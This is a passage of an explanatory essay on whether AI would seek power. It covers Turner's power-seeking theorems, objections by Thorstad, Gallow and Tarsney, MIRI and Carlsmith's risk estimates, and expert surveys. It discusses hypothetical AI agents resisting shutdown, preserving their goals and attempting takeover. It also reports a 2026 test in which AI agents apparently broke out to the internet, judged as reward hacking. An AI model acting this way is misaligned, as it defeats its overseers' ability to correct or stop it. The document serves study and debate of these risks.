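The proof pairs reward functions. If shutting down is best under some order, swapping the rewards of Off and A makes continuing best. Every order that favours shutting down therefore has a partner that favours continuing, so orders that favour shutting down can't be in the majority. This is why the general theorem guarantees only that at least half of the permutations make the larger set of outcomes at least as good as the smaller one. The figure of three quarters comes from counting the cases in this example. The theorem applies whenever the larger set contains a copy of the smaller one, after some relabelling of states,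 and the two sets don't overlap with the agent's other options. In the video game Pac-Man, for instance, dying immediately leads to one final screen while staying alive leads to thousands of possible outcomes, so most reward functions favour staying alive.

Turner and colleagues define the power of a state as the average, over a range of reward functions, of how well an agent could do from there. Let R(s) be the reward for being in state s, and let V*(s) be the most reward the agent could collect starting from s. The discount rate γ lies between 0 and 1, and a reward t steps away counts γᵗ times as much as an immediate one. Then

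Power(s) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × the average of [V*(s) − R(s)].

The subtraction removes the reward for the agent's current state, and the fraction stops the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. If each reward is a random number between 0 and 1, an agent that is switched off has power 1/2, the average of one such number. An agent that can choose freely among three permanent outcomes has power 3/4, the average of the highest of three such numbers.

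More power in this sense isn't always worth having. In an example from Turner and colleagues, one action leads to a state with a power of 3/4 and another to a state with a power of 2/3. The first action is optimal only a third of the time, because getting the extra power is a detour for most reward functions.

The theorem covers agents that act optimally in a finite world they can fully observe. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) includes a theorem that extends the power-seeking result to nearly optimal policies. The claim that very patient agents would accumulate resources at everyone else's expense is only a conjecture, and Turner and colleagues say they have not proved that superintelligent AI will seek power.

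The word "most" also depends on a choice of measure. The theorem counts each permutation of the rewards once, much as someone applying the principle of indifference might count each edge length once. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that some permutations may be more likely than others, and that designers usually try to specify a good reward function. If each of the six orders that favour shutting down were nine times as likely as each of the other 18, the agent would shut down 75% of the time, even though the theorem would still be true.

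### From useful to catastrophic

Thorstad thinks that people who appeal to instrumental convergence often move between three claims:

- **Goal realisation:** certain things, such as power, would help an agent achieve its goals, for a wide range of goals and situations.
- **Goal pursuit:** a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things.
- **Catastrophic goal pursuit:** they would be likely to pursue them so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose its power, with catastrophic results.

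Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the rule of law. Very few people try to rule the world, and he doubts that this is only because they expect to fail, since most would find world domination unappealing.

Defenders of catastrophic goal pursuit often reply that AI will be misaligned and so won't share these scruples. Thorstad answers that misalignment comes in degrees. A system that placed slightly too much value on people drinking green tea would be misaligned, but nobody should expect it to overthrow humanity. For the argument to work, the AI must either care far too little about human disempowerment or value something else so much that a feasible amount of it would outweigh that disempowerment. Thorstad accepts that training sometimes goes wrong. One system,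 rewarded for leaving few visibly dry tomato plants, learned to put a bucket over its head. But he argues that no known case comes close to the degree of error required, and that many involve very simple systems.

The tea example is less reassuring if the system is a strict maximiser. Suppose it gives 1,000 points to a future in which people stay in charge, and one point for every million extra cups of tea. Overvaluing tea in this way would hardly matter in an ordinary week. But a plan that disempowered everyone and produced two billion extra cups would score 2,000 points, so the system would prefer it. If the points for tea stopped at ten, no quantity of tea could outweigh human control. So whether an error is mild depends on how the score grows as well as on how the system behaves in familiar situations.

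Thorstad also has three objections to using the theorem as evidence for catastrophic goal pursuit. His first is that the theorem supports the wrong conclusion. An aversion to shutdown would help explain why people couldn't stop a system that was trying to take over, but it doesn't explain why the system would try. An agent with more power in Turner's sense is only better able to achieve its goals, which might include saving the whales.

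He also objects that the threat may be easy to remove, as his Dreamland example was meant to show. His last objection is that an agent acts on its own values, not on permutations of them. Suppose a man sees an old lady trying to cross the street. He values helping her at 1, robbing her at −100, blackmailing her at −150 and murdering her at −500. These values can be assigned to the four actions in 24 ways, and in three quarters of them the man would prefer a crime. This is the same proportion as in the shutdown example, but it gives no reason to think the man only narrowly avoided becoming a criminal.

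This is a good objection to treating the theorem as an estimate of what AI will do, but a weaker reason for confidence. The man's values are stable because of his nature and upbringing, and we know a lot about how those usually turn out. Thorstad expects a superintelligence with imperfect training to learn enough about morality to see that shutting itself down is better than disempowering humanity. It might well learn that, but the difficulty is predicting whether it would care.

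### If the goals really were random

The philosophers Gallow and Tarsney suppose for the sake of argument that an AI's goals are random, and ask what a rational agent would then be likely to do.

Gallow calls his agent Sia. He assumes that she gives every possible world a score, that our expected score is the same for every world, and that learning her score for one world reveals nothing about her scores for the others. He proves that, under these assumptions, she is equally likely to prefer either of any two plans. This result supports the symmetry rebuttal only for choices between two plans. He finds three biases when Sia has more than two options or makes a series of decisions.

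Sia is somewhat more likely to choose acts that leave less to chance. An act certain to produce one world gets that world's score, whether high or low. A gamble gets an average of several worlds' scores, which tends to be middling and so is less often the highest available. In one of Gallow's examples with three acts, Sia has about a 38%, 33% and 29% chance of choosing each.

She also tends to keep her present desires. Suppose she can keep them and then choose between two prizes, or adopt new desires that will make her take the first prize. Keeping them leaves two possible results and changing them leaves only one. If all three are equally likely to be her favourite, she keeps her desires two times out of three. (*A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* disputes a stronger version of this idea, arguing that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals.)

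Finally, she favours choices that lead to more choices. If she can take today's prize or wait and choose one of four later ones, and each of the five is equally likely to be her favourite, she has an 80% chance of waiting.

Gallow does not conclude from this that Sia would take over. He imagines that she can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette, after which she faces the same choice again if she survives. Other things being equal, random desires make her more likely to play, because playing can lead to more choices. So a bias towards having more choices need not favour survival. Killing everyone might also leave her with fewer choices, since other agents tend to create decisions for her to make. And one act can be more likely than another and still be unlikely. A person asked to name a number up to a billion is more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but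 will probably say neither.

Gallow's assumption that the scores are independent is doubtful, for the same reason as in Marklund and colleagues' first theorem. If Sia likes a world with a trillion paperclips, she will probably also like one with a trillion and one. Real targets often reward a feature that many worlds share, and controlling a lot of matter would usually help to increase that feature. His results therefore apply more to agents whose scores for different worlds are unrelated than to agents that maximise one simple quantity.

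Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, does not need this assumption. He requires only that we have no reason to expect one outcome to score higher than another, that we rule out no pattern of scores, and that the agent isn't indifferent between all outcomes. He counts an agent as more powerful when it can bring about a wider range of probability distributions over outcomes. If one position allows everything a second does and more, a randomly chosen agent is more likely to choose the first. If the first position extends the range in every direction, the agent is almost certain to choose it and would accept some risk to get it.

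On this account, survival is usually worth having, because a living agent could normally get the same result as a dead one by doing nothing. Most real choices are harder to rank, because they open some possibilities and close others. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. One position lets the agent veto one outcome, leaving the other three equally likely. Another lets it boost one outcome's probability to 1/2, leaving the others at 1/6 each.

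| How the agent scores the outcomes | Best expected score with the veto | Best expected score with the boost |
|---|---|---|
| Three are worth 1 and one is worth 0 | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| One is worth 1 and three are worth 0 | 0.33 | 0.50 |

An agent that is easy to please would choose the veto, while one that is hard to please would choose the boost, so we can't tell which a random agent would choose without knowing which kind of agent is more common. Tarsney proves that every complete ranking of situations by power has this problem.

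Absolute power is an exception because an agent that can bring about any outcome with certainty can do at least as well as it could from any other position, whatever it wants. Power that is almost absolute is nearly as attractive. Instrumental convergence is therefore a better guide to how an AI would behave if it had a good chance of controlling the world than if it were one of many rivals. In the second case, seeking power would be risky and might prevent the AI from getting other things it wanted.

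One agent can have more power without others having less. Tarsney imagines a group of friends ordering a pizza. They all like the same toppings, and all would give way if any one of them suggested different ones, so each has absolute power over the pizza. But when people want different things and refuse to give way, one person's power must come at least partly at the expense of someone else's.

Tarsney concludes that the convergence claim contains "a non-trivial grain of truth". That is enough to rebut the view that ignorance of an agent's goals makes every kind of behaviour equally likely, but it doesn't establish a high catastrophe rate. He also doesn't claim that the goals of real AI systems will be random.

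### Targets with a ceiling or a deadline

A good reply to Thorstad's bank example is that he leaves the bank alone because he values things besides money, while a strict maximiser will accept any sacrifice that its measure doesn't count. If its target is money alone, the rule of law matters to it only as a source of gains and losses. On this view, his objection bears mainly on whether advanced AI will be a strict maximiser, which remains in dispute.

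The reply is right about scruples, but a maximiser with no scruples can still have reasons not to seize power. The attempt might fail or take too long, and either could lower the maximiser's score. Gallow's example is an AI whose only goal is to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible. Stopping to hoard resources or develop advanced technology would delay the delivery.

Whether a maximiser would gain by trying to seize power depends heavily on its target. Let c be the expected score of the best plan that leaves people in charge, and w the expected score after a successful takeover. If a failed attempt scores nothing, the attempt is worthwhile only when its chance of success is greater than c / w. The numbers in the table are invented.

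| Target | c: people stay in charge | w: takeover succeeds | Chance of success needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| As many paperclips as possible | 1 million | 10 trillion | More than one in 10 million |
| A cure for a disease (1 or 0) | 0.10 | 0.90 | More than 11% |
| A full shelf of books (1 or 0) | 0.999 | 1 | More than 99.9% |
| Milk within the hour (1 or 0) | 0.98 | 0 (too late) | None is high enough |

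The paperclip maximiser would try to seize power on almost any chance of success, so the reply to Thorstad largely succeeds for targets with no practical ceiling. The other three scores can't go above 1, but their results differ widely, so a ceiling alone doesn't make a target safe. All the scores in Tarsney's model also have ceilings, and his agents still find nearly absolute power attractive. The risk depends on how close the system can get to its ceiling while people remain in charge.

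The shutdown example shows the same thing if three of the four outcomes get a reward of 1 and the other gets 0. Of the four ways to assign these rewards, one gives Off the 0, so the agent strictly prefers to continue. In the other three, shutting down is as good as anything else. The theorem still holds, since no assignment makes shutting down strictly better, but the agent now has any reason to resist in only one quarter of the assignments, down from three quarters.

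This protection weakens as the system becomes more capable. A system that was 99.99% sure a takeover would succeed would attempt one to make the shelf slightly more secure, unless people were nearly certain to let it succeed at its task anyway. It might also take smaller precautions that don't put its score at risk, such as locking the library. People are most likely to want a powerful AI for tasks like the cure, where permitted methods offer only a small chance of success and control over the world's laboratories might help a great deal.

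A short deadline removes the incentive in a different way, because power that arrives too late is useless to the system. Turner and colleagues' average-reward result assumes an agent that is as patient as possible. With a discount rate of 0, an agent cares only about its next step. Suppose that continuing leads first to a corridor with its own reward, and only then to A, B or C. The agent compares only Off and the corridor, so continuing is optimal in half of the possible orders instead of three quarters.

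Milder impatience can also help. If a reward counts half as much for each day of delay, one 30 days away counts about a billionth as much as one today. In the paperclip example, a takeover multiplies the score by only ten million. If it took 30 days and the permitted paperclips were available at once, it wouldn't be worth attempting even with certain success. This discount wouldn't deter an AI that could take over in an afternoon.

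So the reply to Thorstad doesn't hold for every quantity. A strict maximiser may have little reason to seize power if its target is nearly satisfied or expires soon. But harm that isn't part of its target would still not deter it. The milk robot would gain nothing by taking over the world, but it might run over a pedestrian to save ten seconds, and consequences after the hour was up would not affect its score.

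## What the argument does in debates about how hard alignment is

People who broadly agree that nobody has a safe target for a strong maximiser still draw very different conclusions about what to do, partly because they disagree about how much else has to go wrong before a catastrophe.

### Stopping, or building something else

MIRI treats the argument as a reason to stop developing advanced AI. Its research leadership puts the chance of human extinction above 90% unless governments respond soon and aggressively. It wants governments to create an "off switch" by tracking the necessary hardware and confining advanced AI work to a limited number of monitored sites, so that they can shut down or ban projects.

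MIRI doesn't think it would help if the most responsible country or company built superintelligence first. This follows from its emphasis on the prediction problem, since who the developers are and what they intend would make much difference only if they could install whatever target they chose.

Max Harms, an alignment researcher at MIRI, finds three claims in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*: superintelligence built with modern methods would kill everyone, people may well build it that way, and they should take dramatic action to stop until they have better methods. The argument about maximisers supports only the first. The case for a ban also depends on whether governments could enforce one and what people would give up under it. Harms sees a ban as a way to gain time for alignment research, which MIRI thinks could take several generations.

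Harms says his pessimism comes from years of looking for solutions and finding none. He thinks a non-expert who came away from the book as pessimistic as its authors would probably be making a mistake. So part of the case for a halt rests on experience that outsiders can't easily assess.

For researchers who expect to build more limited systems, the argument describes a design to avoid. A commenter on the 2023 LessWrong post *Current AIs Provide Nearly No Data Relevant to AGI Alignment* argued that AI no cleverer than people could still be extremely useful. If it were well aligned, cheap and 100 times as fast as a human, it could do far more alignment research in a year than people have done so far. Nobody would have to give such a system a target for the whole future.

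The commenter also hoped that such systems would have to plan in writing. A language model writes in small pieces, with one pass through its network for each. If it couldn't do much planning within a single pass, it would have to write its plans down where people could read them. The commenter put the chance that AI able to automate research would have this limitation at about 15%, while another participant thought it much more likely. A third warned that developers were not on course to ensure that a model's written reasoning reflected its actual reasoning. MIRI opposes the broader strategy because it considers alignment research too complex to entrust to AI that might itself be misaligned.

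### One premise among six

In his 2021 report, Carlsmith gave each premise a probability, assuming the earlier ones were true. The third premise is closest to the choice and prediction problems.

| Premise (by 2070) | Probability | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| People can build AI that plans, understands power and outperforms them at powerful tasks | 65% | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to build it | 80% | 52% |
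| Avoiding unintended power-seeking is much harder than building systems that are tempting to deploy anyway | 40% | 20.8% |
| Some deployed systems seek power and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
| This ends in the permanent disempowerment of nearly everyone | 40% | 5.4% |
| That is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

If someone proved the third premise and the other probabilities stayed the same, the total would rise from about 5% to about 13%. To reach 10% by changing that premise alone, Carlsmith would have had to raise it from 40% to nearly 80%. (His 2022 revision put the total above 10%.)

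He chose 40% even though he expected it to be very difficult to build a system that would never seek power under any circumstances. Developers need only a system that doesn't seek power in the circumstances it meets, and they can limit its abilities and monitor it. He also thought that training strongly against visible power-seeking might help a lot. A target that would be disastrous if maximised without limit might therefore be tolerable in a system with limited abilities and opportunities.

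The later premises allow for people to respond. Carlsmith compared $1 trillion of damage to about six Hurricane Katrinas. He thought failures on that scale could lead to product recalls, new laws and international agreements, though he was pessimistic about cooperation between countries. Someone could be convinced that a maximiser would try to take over and still expect people to stop the early attempts and learn from them.

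Carlsmith advised readers not to rely heavily on these numbers. People may not fully imagine a world in which the earlier premises are true, and they may be reluctant to give any premise a very high probability, so each added premise lowers the overall estimate. The conclusion could also be true if one of the premises were false, so he regarded the result as a lower bound.

Harms makes similar objections against Bentham's Bulldog, a pseudonymous philosophy blogger who reviewed the book. The blogger gave a 90% chance that people would build superintelligent agents, a 30% chance that ordinary training would fail to align them, and a 30% chance that better methods would fail too. He then gave a 40% chance that nobody would shut the systems down after a near miss, and an 80% chance that they could defeat humanity. Multiplying these figures gives 2.6%.

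Harms calls this the multiple-stage fallacy, a name he credits to Yudkowsky. He shows how arbitrary stages can be by imagining that humanity must survive superintelligence in each of the next hundred years. A 99% chance of survival each year implies a 63% chance of extinction over the century. The example shows that dividing a problem into stages can raise an estimate as well as lower it, but it doesn't show that 2.6% is too low. His objection that the estimate leaves out some routes to disaster is stronger. People might use an obedient AI to make a biological weapon, for instance, though the blogger did estimate the risk from misuse separately, at 8%.

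The estimates also aren't directly comparable. MIRI's figure assumes that governments don't intervene, while the blogger's allows for a worldwide ban. Carlsmith's includes a 35% chance that nobody can build the relevant systems by 2070, and it rises to about 10% if his first two premises are true. People with low estimates can still take the risk seriously. The blogger calls a 2.6% risk insane and wants much more work on alignment, although he thinks the book puts too much emphasis on a ban.

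### Whether the case makes predictions

Barnett and colleagues object that Yudkowsky and Soares's case can't be tested. They want a theory that predicts something about earlier systems, not an existing hostile superintelligence as proof, and they say that a theory with predictions only about superintelligence can't be falsified in practice. Millions of people use AI every day in situations its training didn't cover, yet they rarely if ever catch it plotting to kill everyone. Barnett and colleagues add that Yudkowsky and Soares didn't foresee friendly language models but have always said their theory is compatible with them.

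*Current AIs Provide Nearly No Data* argues that the classic warnings about AI concern systems that model the world and plan as people do, but much more capably. The post doesn't count language models among these systems, and says that studying such systems through language models is like studying philosophical debate through gorilla brains. It accepts the optimists' view that language models contain no hidden planner, but concludes from this that they can't become generally intelligent, not that general intelligence would be safe.

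The post predicts from this answer that developers could make language models a thousand times larger without risking extinction, as long as they kept the same training setup. It also predicts that such models would never found new fields of science on their own, because the limit that makes them safe also limits their ability. A language model that founded a new field on its own and remained safe would count against the post, as would one that plotted to take over.

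Commenters thought the post's title went too far, and its author partly conceded the point. One commenter said that the good behaviour of ordinary chatbots was weak evidence about far more powerful systems, but that researchers could learn a lot from careful experiments on models they had deliberately trained to misbehave. Sceptics often dismiss such results as artificial, a habit someone complained about in response to Barnett and colleagues. Tests of current systems won't bring the two sides closer together if each dismisses the behaviour that counts against its view.

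Events in 2026 have made it harder to treat language models as a separate class. According to Insider.gr's Greek version of a Bloomberg article, OpenAI's models broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test, without the knowledge of the researchers running it. Hundreds of AI agents had coordinated to reach the open internet. METR, an independent group that investigated the attack, judged in August 2026 that its main purpose seemed to be finding out how the test was scored. That looks more like reward hacking than a long-term plan, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that such systems merely react. A defender of the 2023 post could say that training methods have changed since then. That is a fair reply once, but giving it after every surprise would prove Barnett and colleagues right.

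MIRI's case includes some claims about existing systems. MIRI expects AI to look more goal-directed as it improves at long tasks, and cites o1, a 2024 OpenAI model that planned and persisted more than its predecessors. This prediction could fail, because developers might build AI that completes months-long projects but readily drops them when someone objects. MIRI also expects the first systems that deceive their testers to do it badly. This prediction is much harder to refute, because clumsy deception would confirm it, while a lack of visible deception could mean that the systems had become good at it.

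Barnett and colleagues say that language models have become much more controllable since GPT-1 because developers released them, noticed problems and fixed them, and they expect this to continue. They compare future AI systems to Microsoft, which nobody can easily shut down but which can't take over the world. They think systems with that much power would give people time to find and correct mistakes. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that engineers can test their ideas only on AI too weak to kill everyone, and that those ideas must then work the first time on AI strong enough to do so.

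### What would change people's minds

People on both sides have named some observations that would matter:

- Barnett and colleagues want specific evidence that friendly-seeming AI systems are hiding hostile motives. They also accept that a sudden jump from AI too weak to resist control to AI able to destroy humanity would leave no time for gradual correction.
- MIRI would want a scientific consensus that people can build superintelligence without destroying themselves. It says a theory of intelligence might in principle connect a system's behaviour in training to its behaviour with real power, but that the final test would still be the real situation.
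- Carlsmith would be much less worried, at least for the next half-century, if he learned that one of his premises was false.
- The commenter who hoped for written plans would be reassured by powerful agents that could do no serious planning except in readable text.

Harms says that good behaviour alone would not persuade him that language models are aligned. He thinks human values are complex and fragile, and that training on people's approval reproduces their errors. If slaveholders had trained an AI this way, he argues, it would have learned to defend slavery. He wants an account of how training would capture what is good without also capturing such biases. His position is coherent, but it means his opponents can't refute him by pointing to well-behaved models.

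The Forecasting Research Institute searched more systematically for decisive observations in a study published in 2024. It brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI. The concerned group gave a 20% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, and the sceptical group gave 0.12%. Together they looked for the questions that would most change their estimates and would be answered by 2030. One of the best was whether independent testers would find that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. But the institute expected one of the top questions to close only about one percentage point of the gap, and neither group moved far towards the other during the study. Most of their disagreement therefore seems to be about things neither group expects to learn this decade.

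The most decisive observation may come too late to be useful, because if the pessimists are right about superintelligence, nobody will be alive to use it. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, the safety researcher Geoffrey Irving (2026) puts the chance that smarter-than-human AI will kill everyone at about 50%.

### What researchers think

The research project AI Impacts has repeatedly surveyed people who publish at leading AI venues since 2016. *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, which reports on the 2023 round of 2,778 respondents, describes a question based on Stuart Russell's summary of the alignment problem. Russell warns that a capable system may make excellent decisions in pursuit of an objective that doesn't quite match human values. He says such a system will try to keep running and acquire resources, and may push things its objective leaves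 out to extremes. His warning is close to the numbered argument about maximisers.

In that round, 41% of respondents called this a "very important problem", the answer just below "among the most important problems in the field". In *AI Impacts Survey December 2023 Edition*, Zvi Mowshowitz calls it crazy not to choose the higher answer. People often respond that a problem is important only if researchers have a reasonable way to attack it. The survey's respondents may or may not have used that standard. Someone can also reject a step in Russell's argument, or expect developers to solve the problem, and still think it important.

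More researchers may worry about AI than know the argument's technical parts. In a survey of 111 AI experts that Severin Field published in 2025, 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence. Some may have known the idea under another name, but many evidently had other reasons for concern. The least concerned experts were also the least familiar with such ideas. Studying the arguments may persuade people, or people who are already worried may be more likely to study them.

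Field also asked when people should build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists four possible answers, paraphrased here as never, one day but not soon, fairly soon but without rushing, and as fast as possible. Fears about jobs, war or surveillance could lead a person to choose any answer except the last. The same fears could also have influenced responses to the survey that Sandle (2026) describes in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned wanted to slow or stop work on the most advanced systems.

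AI Impacts published the latest round of its survey, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, in September 2026, but collected the answers in December 2024. The figures below come from Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report. AI Impacts invited 19,874 people who had published at six leading venues in 2023. About 10% replied, and 1,580 remained after it removed those it had invited by mistake. When asked how likely future AI advances were to cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", respondents gave a median of 10% and a mean of 18.3%. Across three versions of the question, 51% gave a chance of at least 10%, and 26% at least 25%.

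The median had doubled from 5% in 2023, but the mean had risen only from 16.2%. People tend to answer in round numbers, so a modest shift in opinion can move the median from one round number to the next. The sample probably also includes too few people from the leading AI companies, which now publish less at these venues.

Estimates vary greatly depending on who answers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) put a similar question to an audience at Harvard. Their median answer before the event was in the 40% to 60% range. The respondents had chosen to attend a discussion of AI risk, and they answered on the assumption that development would continue unimpeded.

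Wording also affects the answers. In the 2024 round, researchers gave an even chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, but their date for the automation of every occupation was 2098, although the two milestones sound almost the same. The risk question seems less sensitive to wording. AI Impacts' *FAQ* reports that three of the four versions asked in 2023 produced a median of 5%, and the other produced 10%.

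Even correctly worded questions can lead to misleading reports. The Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel of experts to predict what share of the panel would later say that AI had progressed rapidly by 2030. The average answer was 23%. According to a note under *Introducing LEAP*, the institute first reported this as the probability of rapid progress and later corrected the error.

No survey can show whether the argument about maximisers is sound. Few of the researchers in the 2023 round had thought at length about AI's long-term effects, and a percentage doesn't include the reasoning behind it. Financial Express' *'AI could kill all humans'* reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI would kill all humans within a decade above 10%. He also said researchers had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, and that the risk from current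 models was low. Someone could reach the same three conclusions whether they expected a maximiser, a schemer with some other goal, or a reckless race between companies.
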